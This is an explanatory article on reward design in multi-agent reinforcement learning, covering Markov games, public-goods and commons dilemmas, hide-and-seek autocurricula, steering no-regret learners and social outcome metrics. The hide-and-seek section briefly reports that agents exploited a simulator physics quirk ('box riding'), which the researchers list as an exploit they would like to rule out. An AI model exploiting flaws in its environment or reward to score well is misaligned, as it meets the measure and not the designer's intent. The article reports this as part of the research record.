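# Designing rewards to produce wanted group behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning

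## How individual rewards can lead a group astray

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers have used it on warehouse robots, self-driving cars, board games and electronic markets. After each action, an agent receives a number called a reward, and it learns to behave in ways that increase its total reward. Reward design is the choice of those numbers. For a single agent, the designer needs a reward that rises when the agent does what the designer wants. Having many agents adds a further difficulty, because every agent can succeed at raising its own reward while the group does badly, even when the learning algorithm works correctly.

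### Agents, rewards and Markov games

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines an agent as an entity that receives information about an environment and chooses actions that influence it. In practice, an agent is usually software that controls a robot, a vehicle or a figure in a game. The information it receives at each step is its observation, which may cover only a small part of the environment. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions, and learning changes this rule. The reward is only a score and does not show which action would have been better, so the agent has to find that out by trying others.

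An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time. Most work discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number at or just below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. An episode is one run of the environment from its starting state to its end.

The standard mathematical model for many such agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It comes from game theory in the 1950s, and Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought it into machine learning in 1994. His complaint about the older single-agent model was that it assumes a stationary environment, which leaves no room for a second agent that also adapts. In a Markov game the environment is at each step in some state $s$, which all the agents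 share. Each agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$, and the picks together form the joint action $\vec{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The state and the joint action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its own reward $r_i(s, \vec{a})$, and its expected return under the joint policy $\vec{\pi}$ is

$$R_i(\vec{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{\pi}}\big[\, r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,2} + \cdots \big],$$

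where $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that agent $i$ receives at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything left to chance.

The definition has hardly changed since; *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the same ingredients for episodes of a fixed length. Two details are especially important for reward design. The reward has an index $i$, so each agent has its own reward function. Each reward also depends on the joint action, so what one agent earns depends on what the others do.

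The model does not restrict how the reward functions relate to each other. They can be identical, as when every robot in a warehouse scores a point whenever any robot completes an order. They can be exact opposites, as in chess. The general case lies in between. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of driving, where all cars gain from avoiding collisions but each also gains from a shorter journey of its own.

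The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is independent learning. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards, as if the others were part of the scenery. A widely used algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q_i(s, a_i)$ of the return that agent $i$ can expect after taking action $a_i$ in state $s$, and corrects it after every step:

$$Q_i(s, a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s, a_i) + \alpha\left[r_i + \gamma \max_{a_i'} Q_i(s', a_i') - Q_i(s, a_i)\right].$$

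Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and the reward just received plus the best return the agent now expects. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring.

An agent that learns independently treats the other agents as part of its environment, so its environment changes as they learn. The chance that agent $i$'s action leads to a given next state depends on the other agents' actions, and therefore on their changing policies. Albrecht and colleagues warn that learning can be unstable as a result and may never converge. They also report that independent learners often compete well with far more elaborate algorithms. One reason is that each independent learner has fewer actions to explore. Two foraging robots with six possible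 actions each have 36 joint actions, and a central learner must explore all of them in every state, while each independent learner explores six.

### When good individual choices make a bad outcome

To say where a group of self-interested learners might end up, researchers borrow the Nash equilibrium from game theory. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected return by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs:

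$$R_i(\pi_i', \vec{\pi}_{-i}) \le R_i(\vec{\pi}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \pi_i',$$

where $\vec{\pi}_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except $i$. The definition says nothing about whether the outcome is any good. It only says that nobody can improve on it alone.

A small game that economists use in laboratory experiments shows how bad it can be. In this public goods game, four agents hold 10 units each. Each decides how many to keep and how many, $c_i$, to put into a common pot. Every unit in the pot pays 0.4 to each of the four agents, whoever put it there, so agent $i$ ends with

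$$10 - c_i + 0.4\,(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4).$$

A contributed unit thus costs its owner 1 and brings that owner 0.4, a loss of 0.6. The same unit brings the group 1.6, a gain of 0.6. If each agent contributes either everything or nothing, the outcomes are these:

| Agents who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
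| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |

When all four agents contribute, each ends with 16. If one free rides by keeping its units, it ends with 22, while the three contributors drop to 12. Whatever the others do, an agent that switches from contributing to keeping gains 6 for itself and lowers the group total by 6. So all four keep their units, and each ends with 10. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium and has the lowest total in the table.

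*Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* gives two general conditions that together put individual and group interests in conflict, whatever the exact numbers. A contributed unit must return less than 1 to its owner, which makes contributing nothing the best choice for each player. The returns from that unit to all players must also add up to more than 1, which makes contributing everything best for the group.

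Such a situation is a social dilemma. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, give three conditions for one. First, the group's total return is higher when an agent cooperates than when it defects, that is, acts selfishly. Second, for each agent, defecting gives a higher individual return in at least one situation. Third, every agent does better when all cooperate than when all defect. The public goods game meets all three conditions. Each switch to contributing raises the total by 6 but lowers the contributor's own return by 6, and each agent gets 16 when all contribute, compared with 10 when none do.

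Agents can have two reasons to defect, and a designer should know which applies. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call them greed, where exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with it, and fear, where mutual defection pays more than cooperating alone. The public goods game has both, since exploiting cooperators pays 22 against 16 for mutual cooperation, and mutual defection pays 10 against 4 for cooperating alone. Their version of the Stag Hunt, a two-player game, has only fear. Two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0 while the defector gets 3. Mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium here, but so is mutual defection, and learners can get stuck there. Making the wanted behaviour an equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will learn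 it.

An equilibrium also does not reliably predict where learning will end, so it is best read as the direction in which the incentives push. Albrecht and colleagues describe an analysis of idealised independent Q-learners in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. It found that the agents can behave chaotically, never converging, and earn more on average than they would at the equilibrium.

### The commons game

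In the public goods game, cooperation is a single decision, but most group behaviour that a designer cares about is not. Leibo and colleagues point out that real dilemmas unfold over time and that agents see only part of their situation. They also note that cooperation is a matter of degree and belongs to a whole policy, so a single action, such as a step to the left, is neither cooperative nor selfish on its own.

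*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the commons game, also known as Harvest, in which individual rewards can lead a group astray. Agents move around a two-dimensional grid and collect apples. Each agent sees a window of the map around itself and can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a beam. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the map resets.

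The catch lies in how apples grow back. At every step, an empty apple site regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within a radius of 2:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if the number nearby stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| more than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 0 | 0 | no regrowth |

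Apples regrow more slowly as agents thin out a patch, and if they pick every apple, none regrow there for the rest of the episode. The total harvest over 1,000 steps is highest when the agents leave enough apples for the patch to keep regrowing.

Agents can interfere with each other by firing the beam, which removes any agent in its path from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses reward directly, but the removed agent can't collect apples while it is out, and the one that fired has spent time chasing and aiming. In the experiments with people that inspired the game, participants could pay a fee to reduce another player's score. Perolat and colleagues consider the beam more realistic because it acts within the game instead of changing scores directly.

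Harvesting fast benefits the individual because the agent that picks an apple keeps the whole reward, while the slower regrowth hurts everyone who harvests there. Suppose that picking one more apple now reduces later harvests by $c$ apples, which $n$ agents would have shared evenly. The picker gains 1 and loses $c/n$. Ignoring discounting, picking benefits the individual whenever $c$ is below $n$, but it benefits the group only when $c$ is below 1. With twelve agents, an agent gains by taking an apple even if that removes eleven later ones. One agent's restraint does not preserve the stock, because another agent can take the apple it left. Perolat and colleagues conclude that problems of this type have Nash equilibria that are poor for the group, and that even an agent able to recognise the problem could not escape it alone.

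Agents fall into this trap because they are in a group. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, whereas independent learners sharing a larger map went through a phase of stripping it bare. Larger groups do worse, as expected from the arithmetic. In a related game that Willis and colleagues used, groups of two to four agents kept up good yields, and groups of five to seven collapsed.

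Grid worlds like this one remain the usual test beds. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds a suite of such dilemmas to run faster on modern hardware. Another common grid world is Clean Up, where apples grow only while somebody cleans a river. It is the public goods game stretched out over time, since the agent that cleans gives up time it could spend eating, while every agent can eat the apples that grow.

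### The designer's problem

The designer of such a system usually cares about a group outcome, such as the total harvest or how evenly the agents share it. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, assume that the designer can express this goal as a score for the behaviour of the whole system. They call this score world utility; a plainer name is the system-level objective. The Q-learning update above does not include this score. In that update, the designer can express what they want from the group only through $r_i$, agent $i$'s own reward.

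Wolpert and Tumer therefore ask which individual rewards will produce a high group score, given that the agents are good at getting reward. They call this an inverse problem. The designer starts from the wanted group pattern and looks for individual rules that would produce it, whereas economics and biology mostly work from the rules to the pattern.

One way around the problem is to train a single controller for all the agents, with the group score as its reward. This soon becomes impractical. Three robots with six actions each already have 216 joint actions, and each further robot multiplies that number by six. Many systems also lack a reliable channel for a central controller to command every part. Another way is to keep separate learners and give each one the group score, which is called a team reward. In theory this works in the public goods game, because each unit an agent contributes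 now adds 0.6 to its own reward. In larger systems, however, each agent's reward mostly reflects what others did. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of three robots that all try to lift an item and all receive a point, although one of them was too weak to have helped.

The designer's freedom to set rewards depends on who owns the agents. An engineer who builds a constellation of satellites or a fleet of warehouse robots owns every agent in it, and those agents have no interests until the designer supplies them. Wolpert and Tumer write that "the entire 'psychology' of the individual agents is at our disposal". The designer can replace the payoffs of the public goods game, and the only effort required is finding rewards from which the agents learn well.

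Drivers on a toll road, firms in a market and trading programs that belong to rival banks already have their own goals. An outsider can only add rewards or penalties to these, as Wolpert and Tumer note of antitrust law, which penalizes firms but does not choose their motives. In the public goods game, an outsider who relies on subsidies has to pay more than 0.6 for each contributed unit before contributing becomes the better choice, and somebody has to fund the subsidy. Agents with their own interests may also gain by misreporting what they know or value. Economists design auctions and similar mechanisms to make honesty the better choice, but a designer who owns the agents does not need these mechanisms.

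Even when agents are software, their rewards may represent incentives that a designer cannot freely change. Perolat and colleagues could have chosen any rewards, but they rewarded each agent only for its own apples because the agents stand in for people who share a fishery or a pasture. The owner of twelve harvesting robots on the same grid could change their rewards at will, but a regulator cannot do the same with twelve fishing companies. A reward scheme that preserves the simulated commons may therefore be of no use to the regulator unless the companies have a reason to accept it or the regulator has the power to impose it.

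## Deciding whether to steer a group or study what emerges

Perolat and colleagues built the commons game to see how self-interested learners would behave, and they did not intervene when the apples ran out. The owner of twelve harvesting robots would want to prevent that collapse. These aims call for different experiments, even with the same game and learning algorithm. It is not obvious that a designer should always intervene, because some groups recover by themselves, and some of the cleverest behaviour in the field came from agents whose designers had left most of it unspecified.

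### Describing and prescribing

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, complained that research on multi-agent learning mixed several aims without stating them, which made the results hard to judge. They identified five aims. One is to use learning to compute equilibria, and another, which few researchers pursue, is to find which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other. A third, the descriptive agenda, is to describe how natural agents, such as people, animals or organisations, learn when those around them are learning too. A descriptive model succeeds if it matches what such agents do.

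The other two agendas are prescriptive, meaning that they concern how agents should learn. In the cooperative version, an engineer divides control of one system among several controllers that share a payoff. The controllers must follow the algorithm they are given, so equilibria rarely matter. In the non-cooperative version, the designer builds a single agent to earn a high reward among other agents that may also be learning.

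None of the five agendas is quite reward design, because even the prescriptive ones take the rewards as given and look for a good learning rule. In *Agendas for Multi-Agent Learning*, Gordon (2006) came closer by proposing a further agenda called design, which means setting up the playing field so that agents learn to interact in wanted ways. Most of his examples concern rules and information, such as giving robots that play Capture the Flag a radio link or telling them in advance how to break ties. Choosing their rewards fits the same description. He also noted that such choices are hard to test, because poor results could come from either the design or the learning algorithm.

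Wolpert and Tumer contrast the designer's inverse problem with the forward problem of finding what global behaviour a given set of local rules produces. Let $F(r)$ be a group's behaviour after learning under individual rewards $r$. Someone describing the group picks $r$ and finds $F(r)$, while a designer has a target behaviour $B$ and looks for an $r$ with $F(r) = B$.

The inverse problem can fail in ways that the forward problem doesn't. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (Li, Ren and Lu, 2026) points out that it may have no solution or more than one. The public goods game shows both. Any subsidy above 0.6 per contributed unit leads all four agents to give everything, so a designer who wants full contribution has many to choose from. No subsidy of this kind will reliably get exactly half of the units into the pot, because below 0.6 the agents keep everything, and at 0.6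 they are indifferent and could contribute any amount.

### Twelve harvesters left alone

Perolat and colleagues place their study in the descriptive agenda. This stretches the term slightly because their agents were neural networks, but the agents represented people who share a resource. Twelve agents learned independently, each using a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network form of Q-learning that trains repeatedly on stored experience.

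For about the first 900 episodes, a phase Perolat and colleagues call naivety, the agents were too unskilled to deplete the apples, so the total harvest was close to the highest it would ever reach. They started out moving at random and ate whatever apples they happened to meet. They found no use for the beam and soon stopped firing it.

Then the agents became good at finding apples. From about episode 900, they stripped the map so fast that no apples were left by the middle of an episode. At the low point, the group gathered less than half as many apples as it had at the start, when the agents were acting at random.

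The recovery began around episode 1,500, when agents learned to tag rivals who would otherwise eat scarce apples. They went on to tag even when apples were more and more plentiful. With rivals out of the game, fewer agents harvested at any moment and the apples had time to regrow, so the recovery owed little to restraint. The harvest rose to slightly above its level before the collapse, while the agents spent more and more of their time in time-out. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour. *Gossip Agents* (2026), a study of reputation that uses the same game, also attributes these results to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint.

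To study exclusion, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to hold a territory by staying within a smaller part of the map than the others did and driving them off. It kept its own apples growing and earned more than the other eleven, which generally stripped the rest of the map. The researchers then gave every agent the beam again and varied the walls. Returns were more unequal on maps where each region had a single entrance than on maps with several entrances or no inner walls. A single entrance is easy to guard, and the first agent to learn how could take most of the rewards for a long time. On a map where one region also grew apples faster than the rest, the other agents never caught up.

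The recovered state was also worse than the best one possible. Perolat and colleagues estimated the return an agent gets from a policy that tags and from one that doesn't, for every possible mix of the two in the group. Late in training, tagging gave an agent a higher return whatever the others did, so every agent tags in equilibrium. But the group's average return was highest when seven of the agents didn't tag.

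A good descriptive study can show a designer behaviour that nobody wrote into the agents and that a curve of their rewards would not reveal, as this one did with territories and exclusion. The results also suggest where to look in the human case, because lobster fishers have divided up their grounds in much the same way, as have people in laboratory versions of the game. The model shows that trial and error can be enough to manage a commons. But Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out bargaining, persuasion and appeals to officials, so it can't show that people manage their commons the same way.

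Studying what emerges can also keep a designer from rewarding the wrong thing. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026), independent learners ended up foraging in groups even though each improved only its own search for food. The study suggests that much herding and flocking that seems to come from a social drive may be a by-product of individuals using a resource well. If so, an engineer who wants robots to gather may not need to reward gathering, and may have more success changing how the resource behaves.

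### Skills that nobody asked for

Another reason to leave a group alone is that it may discover something useful. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argue this in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, using a board game as an example. A single player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white stones, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

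An agent that learns alone can become only as clever as its environment requires, so researchers have to keep building harder environments. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem". Agents that learn together can set problems for each other. When one changes its strategy, the others' best responses change too, so they have to learn something new. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. An agent can then explore by playing as well as it knows how, instead of acting randomly, because the other agents keep changing the situation around it.

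Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, produced the best-known example, a simulated game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers move around an area with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place. The hiders each get 1 point per step if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. For the first 40% of each episode the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. No agent ever earns anything for touching a box or a ramp. Six strategies appeared:

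| Strategy | Team | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | both | early in training |
| Building forts out of boxes | hiders | after about 25 million episodes |
| Climbing into forts with ramps | seekers | about 75 million episodes later |
| Locking the ramps far from the fort | hiders | about 10 million episodes later |
| Riding on top of a box to the fort | seekers | after 380 million episodes in total |
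| Locking every box before building | hiders | in response to box riding |

Baker and colleagues expected the locked ramps to end the contest, so box riding surprised them. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs onto the box and pushes itself along while holding it. This works because the simulator lets agents apply force to themselves even when off the ground. Designers would probably have struggled to write a reward for this behaviour in advance.

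For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. These agents moved boxes a good deal when the reward counted only new box positions, but much less when it counted novelty in the whole scene. Training through competition had not required the researchers to choose what counted as novel.

Autocurricula are still not dependable. When Baker and colleagues varied the environment less between episodes, fewer strategies appeared, and agents trained on much smaller batches of data never got as far as locking the ramps. Leibo and colleagues warn that agents can also cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new strategy beats the last one but nobody improves. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models that set and solve their own problems. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports a study in which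 this kind of self-play collapses by default unless someone controls what enters the training data and ties the reward to something real. Even open-ended learning therefore seems to depend on some of the designer's choices.

### The argument for regulating

Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, put the case for stepping in. Their title is more combative than their position. They describe regulation as a complement to observation and don't ask anyone to stop observing. Laid out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

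1. Groups of independent learners can settle on bad outcomes.
2. A designer can state which outcome they want.
3. A designer can set the agents' rewards.
4. Researchers should therefore regulate such groups as well as observe them.

The claim about bad outcomes is true of the commons game, but only under some conditions. Caftory and colleagues reproduced the collapse and later recovery when they trained agents with DQN. They then tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy from its recent play and does not keep old experience. The PPO agents collapsed and stayed collapsed, whatever settings the researchers tried and however long they trained them. The researchers suspect that once every agent harvests greedily, PPO has only greedy harvesting to learn from, which is plausible but untested in their work. The game and the rewards were the same in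 both cases, so the outcome depended on the algorithm, which is the problem Gordon had raised twenty years earlier.

Group size also matters, since the smallest groups that Willis and colleagues trained did not collapse. A designer with three robots might spend months preventing a collapse that would not have happened anyway, so running the group without intervention first is worthwhile.

Under DQN the group recovered on its own, but if peace matters to the designer, it still settled on a bad outcome. Caftory and colleagues rather undersell their own case when they summarise the mature phase as one in which agents balance immediate reward against preserving the commons. By Perolat and colleagues' account, the agents were shooting each other out of the game.

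That example also shows how stating the wanted outcome can go wrong. A designer who asked only for a large harvest would have to accept the mature phase as a success. The omission is easy to fix in the commons game, because a program can measure apples, inequality and time-outs. Caftory and colleagues concede that fixed measures may not be enough where goals are vague, contested or still changing. A formula ranked the episodes in their experiments, and they note that human judges would be noisier and less consistent. They also worry about a social media company using the same techniques on people, which raises the question of who has the right to choose the goal.

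An owner can set the agents' rewards, but a regulator mostly can't. Even an owner controls the behaviour only indirectly, through those rewards. Caftory and colleagues consider hand-written rewards brittle because a small error can lead agents to an equilibrium that nobody intended. Their method instead trains a network to supply the rewards from judgments of whole episodes, and they have tried it only in the commons game.

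Correct rewards can still fail to determine the outcome. Gordon gives the example of two people who go out together every weekend. One prefers opera and the other football. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 4 and the other gets 3. If they go to different events, both get 0. By taking turns they would average 3.5 each, but many standard guarantees for learning algorithms ensure each of them only slightly less than half of that. At that average, they would go to different events more than half the time. The rewards correctly make both people want to go together, but they support many equilibria, so the designer still has to find a way to get the agents to a good one.

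The argument for steering a group is strongest when its owner has already seen it fail and can say what success would look like. That takes some observation, which is probably why Caftory and colleagues ask for regulation "as well" as the study of emergent behaviour, rather than in place of it.

### How much a designer has to know first

A sceptic could go further and argue that designers have to start with the forward problem, which is finding out what agents will do under given rewards, because without that knowledge they can only guess which rewards to choose.

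There is a theorem that supports the sceptic. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, study a repeated game between two players. One of them, the optimiser, tries to steer the other, the learner, through its own choice of moves. The learner uses a no-regret algorithm, meaning that over a long game its average payoff ends up at least about as good as that of the best single action in hindsight. Let $V$ be the most that the optimiser could earn per round by committing to one fixed strategy, given that the learner responds in its own best interest. After $T$ rounds, the optimiser's shortfall is

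$$T \cdot V - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is what it earned in round $t$. If steering works, the shortfall grows more slowly than $T$, so that it becomes negligible per round.

If the optimiser knows the learner's payoffs, it can get arbitrarily close to $V$ per round under mild conditions. Zhang and colleagues show that no method achieves this in general without that knowledge. They construct two games that look identical to the optimiser and differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method the optimiser uses in these games, some no-regret learner makes the shortfall grow in proportion to $T$ in one of them. Steering is possible in the cases they analyse where the optimiser knows more about how the learner updates its behaviour, because it can first infer the learner's payoffs from the learner's reactions.

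This result is a bigger problem for outsiders such as regulators, who have to infer the agents' rewards, than for an engineer who wrote them. However, a regulator who can pay the agents can influence them more than the optimiser in the theorem, which can only choose its own moves. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) notes that most earlier work on steering assumed the designer knew the agents' rewards, and gives a method for inferring them from how the agents respond to payments.

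A designer may also need less knowledge to control what agents do than to control what the group achieves. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) deals with mean-field games, which model populations so large that each agent responds to the crowd as a whole. A planner who does not know how actions change the environment can still steer no-regret agents to any policy it chooses, with a reward that penalises departures from that policy. But the planner can't tell whether the agents could produce a given pattern of crowd behaviour at all. In the commons game, a designer could teach agents to leave the last apple in every patch without knowing anything about regrowth. The designer would need the regrowth rates, or many trial runs, to know that leaving it raises the harvest.

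A designer can make considerable progress in steering a group through trial runs, even without a theory of how the group works. In *Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2026), a small number of learning agents joined a simulated swarm of ants, which coordinate through traces they leave in their surroundings. The learners saw only what was near them and had no model of how the swarm works, yet they learned from experience to push it towards collective order. Wolpert and Tumer hoped for something similar in 1999. The conventional approach was to model the whole system in detail and then tune its parts by hand, which they considered laborious and likely to give fragile results. They wanted the agents' own learning to replace most of this modelling and tuning.

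They also thought that design could lead to understanding. Engineers who wanted better steam engines gave physics its first real understanding of heat and work, and Wolpert and Tumer expected the design of groups to do the same for economics and biology. The analogy is not much evidence that it would. Examples of understanding informing design are easier to find. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) analyses how robots trained on simple rewards come to move together. It finds that they implicitly learn where the risks in their environment lie and use this to coordinate, and it recommends the finding to designers of swarm controllers. On balance, the sceptic is right that a designer needs forward knowledge, but wrong if the claim is that all of it must come before any design.

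### Surprises under a designed reward

Steering a group and studying what emerges can overlap. Hide-and-seek, the standard example of emergence, had thoroughly designed rewards. Baker and colleagues gave each team a shared score, held the seekers still at the start and took 10 points from any agent that strayed too far from the play area. Under those rewards, agents learned to build forts and ride boxes. Some hiders also learned to flee the area altogether, using boxes as shields. Similarly, *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) studies how hierarchies form among agents with a common goal.

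A designer therefore has to keep watching the group after setting the rewards. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) traces unwanted group behaviour to blind spots in the goals that each agent receives. It suggests correcting the reward with expert knowledge of where the effect comes from, which someone has to gain by observing the group. The correction may also create a new problem, since Leibo and colleagues suspect that solving one social dilemma generally creates another. For example, if a group agrees to punish those who overharvest, each member would prefer that someone else did the punishing, and if the group hires guards, someone has to supervise them.

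Steering could also prevent useful discoveries. This worry is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, warn that overly strict rules can suppress agents' autonomy and block emergent behaviour. They are concerned with building test societies that give researchers something to study, and they do not measure how much strict rules harm a working system. Li and colleagues describe a drone swarm that fails under tight constraints and recovers once someone loosens them by about 40%, but they present this as an illustration rather than a record of a flight.

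Whether a lost discovery matters also depends on who would have made it. If Perolat and colleagues had rewarded peace from the start, their agents would probably not have learned to hold territories, and the researchers would have missed a finding with parallels in real fisheries. That loss would not matter to the owner of twelve harvesting robots, provided the robots found another way to keep the apples growing.

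Caftory and colleagues respond to this sort of worry by saying that they want to shape emergence, not eliminate it. The reply is fair if the designer rewards a result and leaves the means open. Hide-and-seek did this, since its reward depended on who could see whom and not on what anyone did with the boxes. But leaving the means open also allows bad ones. Baker and colleagues list box riding among the exploits they would like future environments to rule out, although it is also one of their most striking results. A reward for the total harvest allows both restraint and shooting. Each added condition, such as a penalty for tagging, rules out some unwanted behaviour and perhaps something clever as well.

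### Which groups to steer

Whether to steer a group depends largely on who owns the agents. Lee and colleagues contrast a team of programs that plan, write and review code together with a population of trading agents in a market. The coding team exists to serve a single goal, so its owner can reward it for that goal and has little reason to leave its behaviour to chance. The traders pursue their own profit or that of their users. The company that runs the market can change the rules but not the traders' goals, and it needs to observe the traders to learn whether its rules work. Lee and colleagues imagine a prediction market meant to pool information, where the agents instead follow whoever bets first. The company might respond by delaying the publication of everyone's positions, but only if it had noticed the herding.

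The choice also depends on whether the designer can specify the goal. A warehouse operator can measure success by orders completed per hour and collisions per week, but a researcher studying how territories arise has no such target, and a reward for or against territories would spoil the experiment. Hide-and-seek falls between these cases. Its designers wanted complex skills but could not say which ones, so they set up a simple contest and let the agents develop the skills themselves.

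The choice also depends on how much harm a bad outcome would do. In the commons game it does almost none, because the apples come back at the start of the next episode, so Perolat and colleagues could let the harvest decline for some 600 episodes before it began to recover. A real fishery or a swarm of drones over a crowd can't be reset. For systems like these, the time to let the agents do as they please is in simulation, before anyone deploys them.

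## Writing the wanted group behaviour as a score

To steer a group, a designer has to express the wanted behaviour in a form that a training program can use, usually a system-level objective computed from the record of an episode. A warehouse operator may only need to count orders. The commons game has no such obvious measure, and Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can adequately track a group whose members' interests partly conflict. They recorded four, which they call social outcome metrics. A designer can train for any one or a combination of them, and that choice can determine which of two groups counts as better.

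### The four social metrics

Suppose $N$ agents play an episode of $T$ steps, and let $R_i$ now stand for the plain sum of agent $i$'s rewards in that episode, without discounting. Efficiency is the group's total reward per step:

$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} R_i.$$

Equality compares every agent's return with every other's:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_{i} R_i}.$$

The fraction is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same and $1/N$ when one agent earns everything.

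Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the average step on which agent $i$ received a reward. Steady harvesting through a 1,000-step episode gives about 500. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained plain independent learners on a version of the commons game and got 46, so those agents ate most of their apples right at the start.

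Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step:

$$P = \frac{1}{T}\Big(NT - \sum_{i}\sum_{t} I_{i,t}\Big),$$

where $I_{i,t}$ is 1 if agent $i$ is in time-out at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Caftory and colleagues also divide by $N$, which turns peace into a proportion. With twelve agents and 1,000 steps, 48 hits of 25 steps each take out 1,200 of the 12,000 agent-steps, so peace is 0.9. Researchers average all four metrics over many episodes.

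A designer who tracks several metrics can see changes that the harvest alone would hide. In the run that Perolat and colleagues describe, sustainability was already falling while the harvest was still close to its peak, so tracking sustainability would have given the designer some warning of the collapse. During the recovery, a fall in the peace metric revealed the tagging behind the larger harvest.

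Each metric can also be high when the outcome is bad. Efficiency doesn't depend on who gets the apples. Equality is 1 even if every agent gets only one apple. Sustainability would be highest if the agents waited until the last few steps and then ate everything. Peace is based on the number of time-outs, so a group gets a high score if its members keep away from one well-armed agent.

### How the choice of score reverses a ranking

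Suppose four agents end an episode with returns of 40, 4, 4 and 2, and under a different reward scheme each ends with 10. The unequal group has the higher total, 50 compared with 40. The returns of its six pairs of agents differ by 36, 36, 38, 0, 2 and 2, which add up to 114. The formula counts each pair twice, so the Gini coefficient is $228/400 = 0.57$ and equality is 0.43, compared with 1 for the equal group.

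Another common score is Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the returns:

$$W = (R_1 R_2 \cdots R_N)^{1/N}.$$

Nash welfare shares a name with the Nash equilibrium but does not measure whether agents would want to change their behaviour. For a fixed total, it is highest when all returns are equal, and it falls towards zero as any one return does. The unequal group has a Nash welfare of $1280^{1/4}$, or about 6, and the equal group has 10. A designer who trains for Nash welfare would therefore keep the scheme that produced the equal group, even though the unequal group has the higher total.

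Adding another possible outcome, in which three agents earn 20 and one earns nothing, separates the scores further:

| Returns | Total | Equality | Total × equality | Nash welfare | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 4, 4, 2 | 50 | 0.43 | 21.5 | 6.0 | 2 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 20, 20, 20, 0 | 60 | 0.75 | 45 | 0 | 0 |

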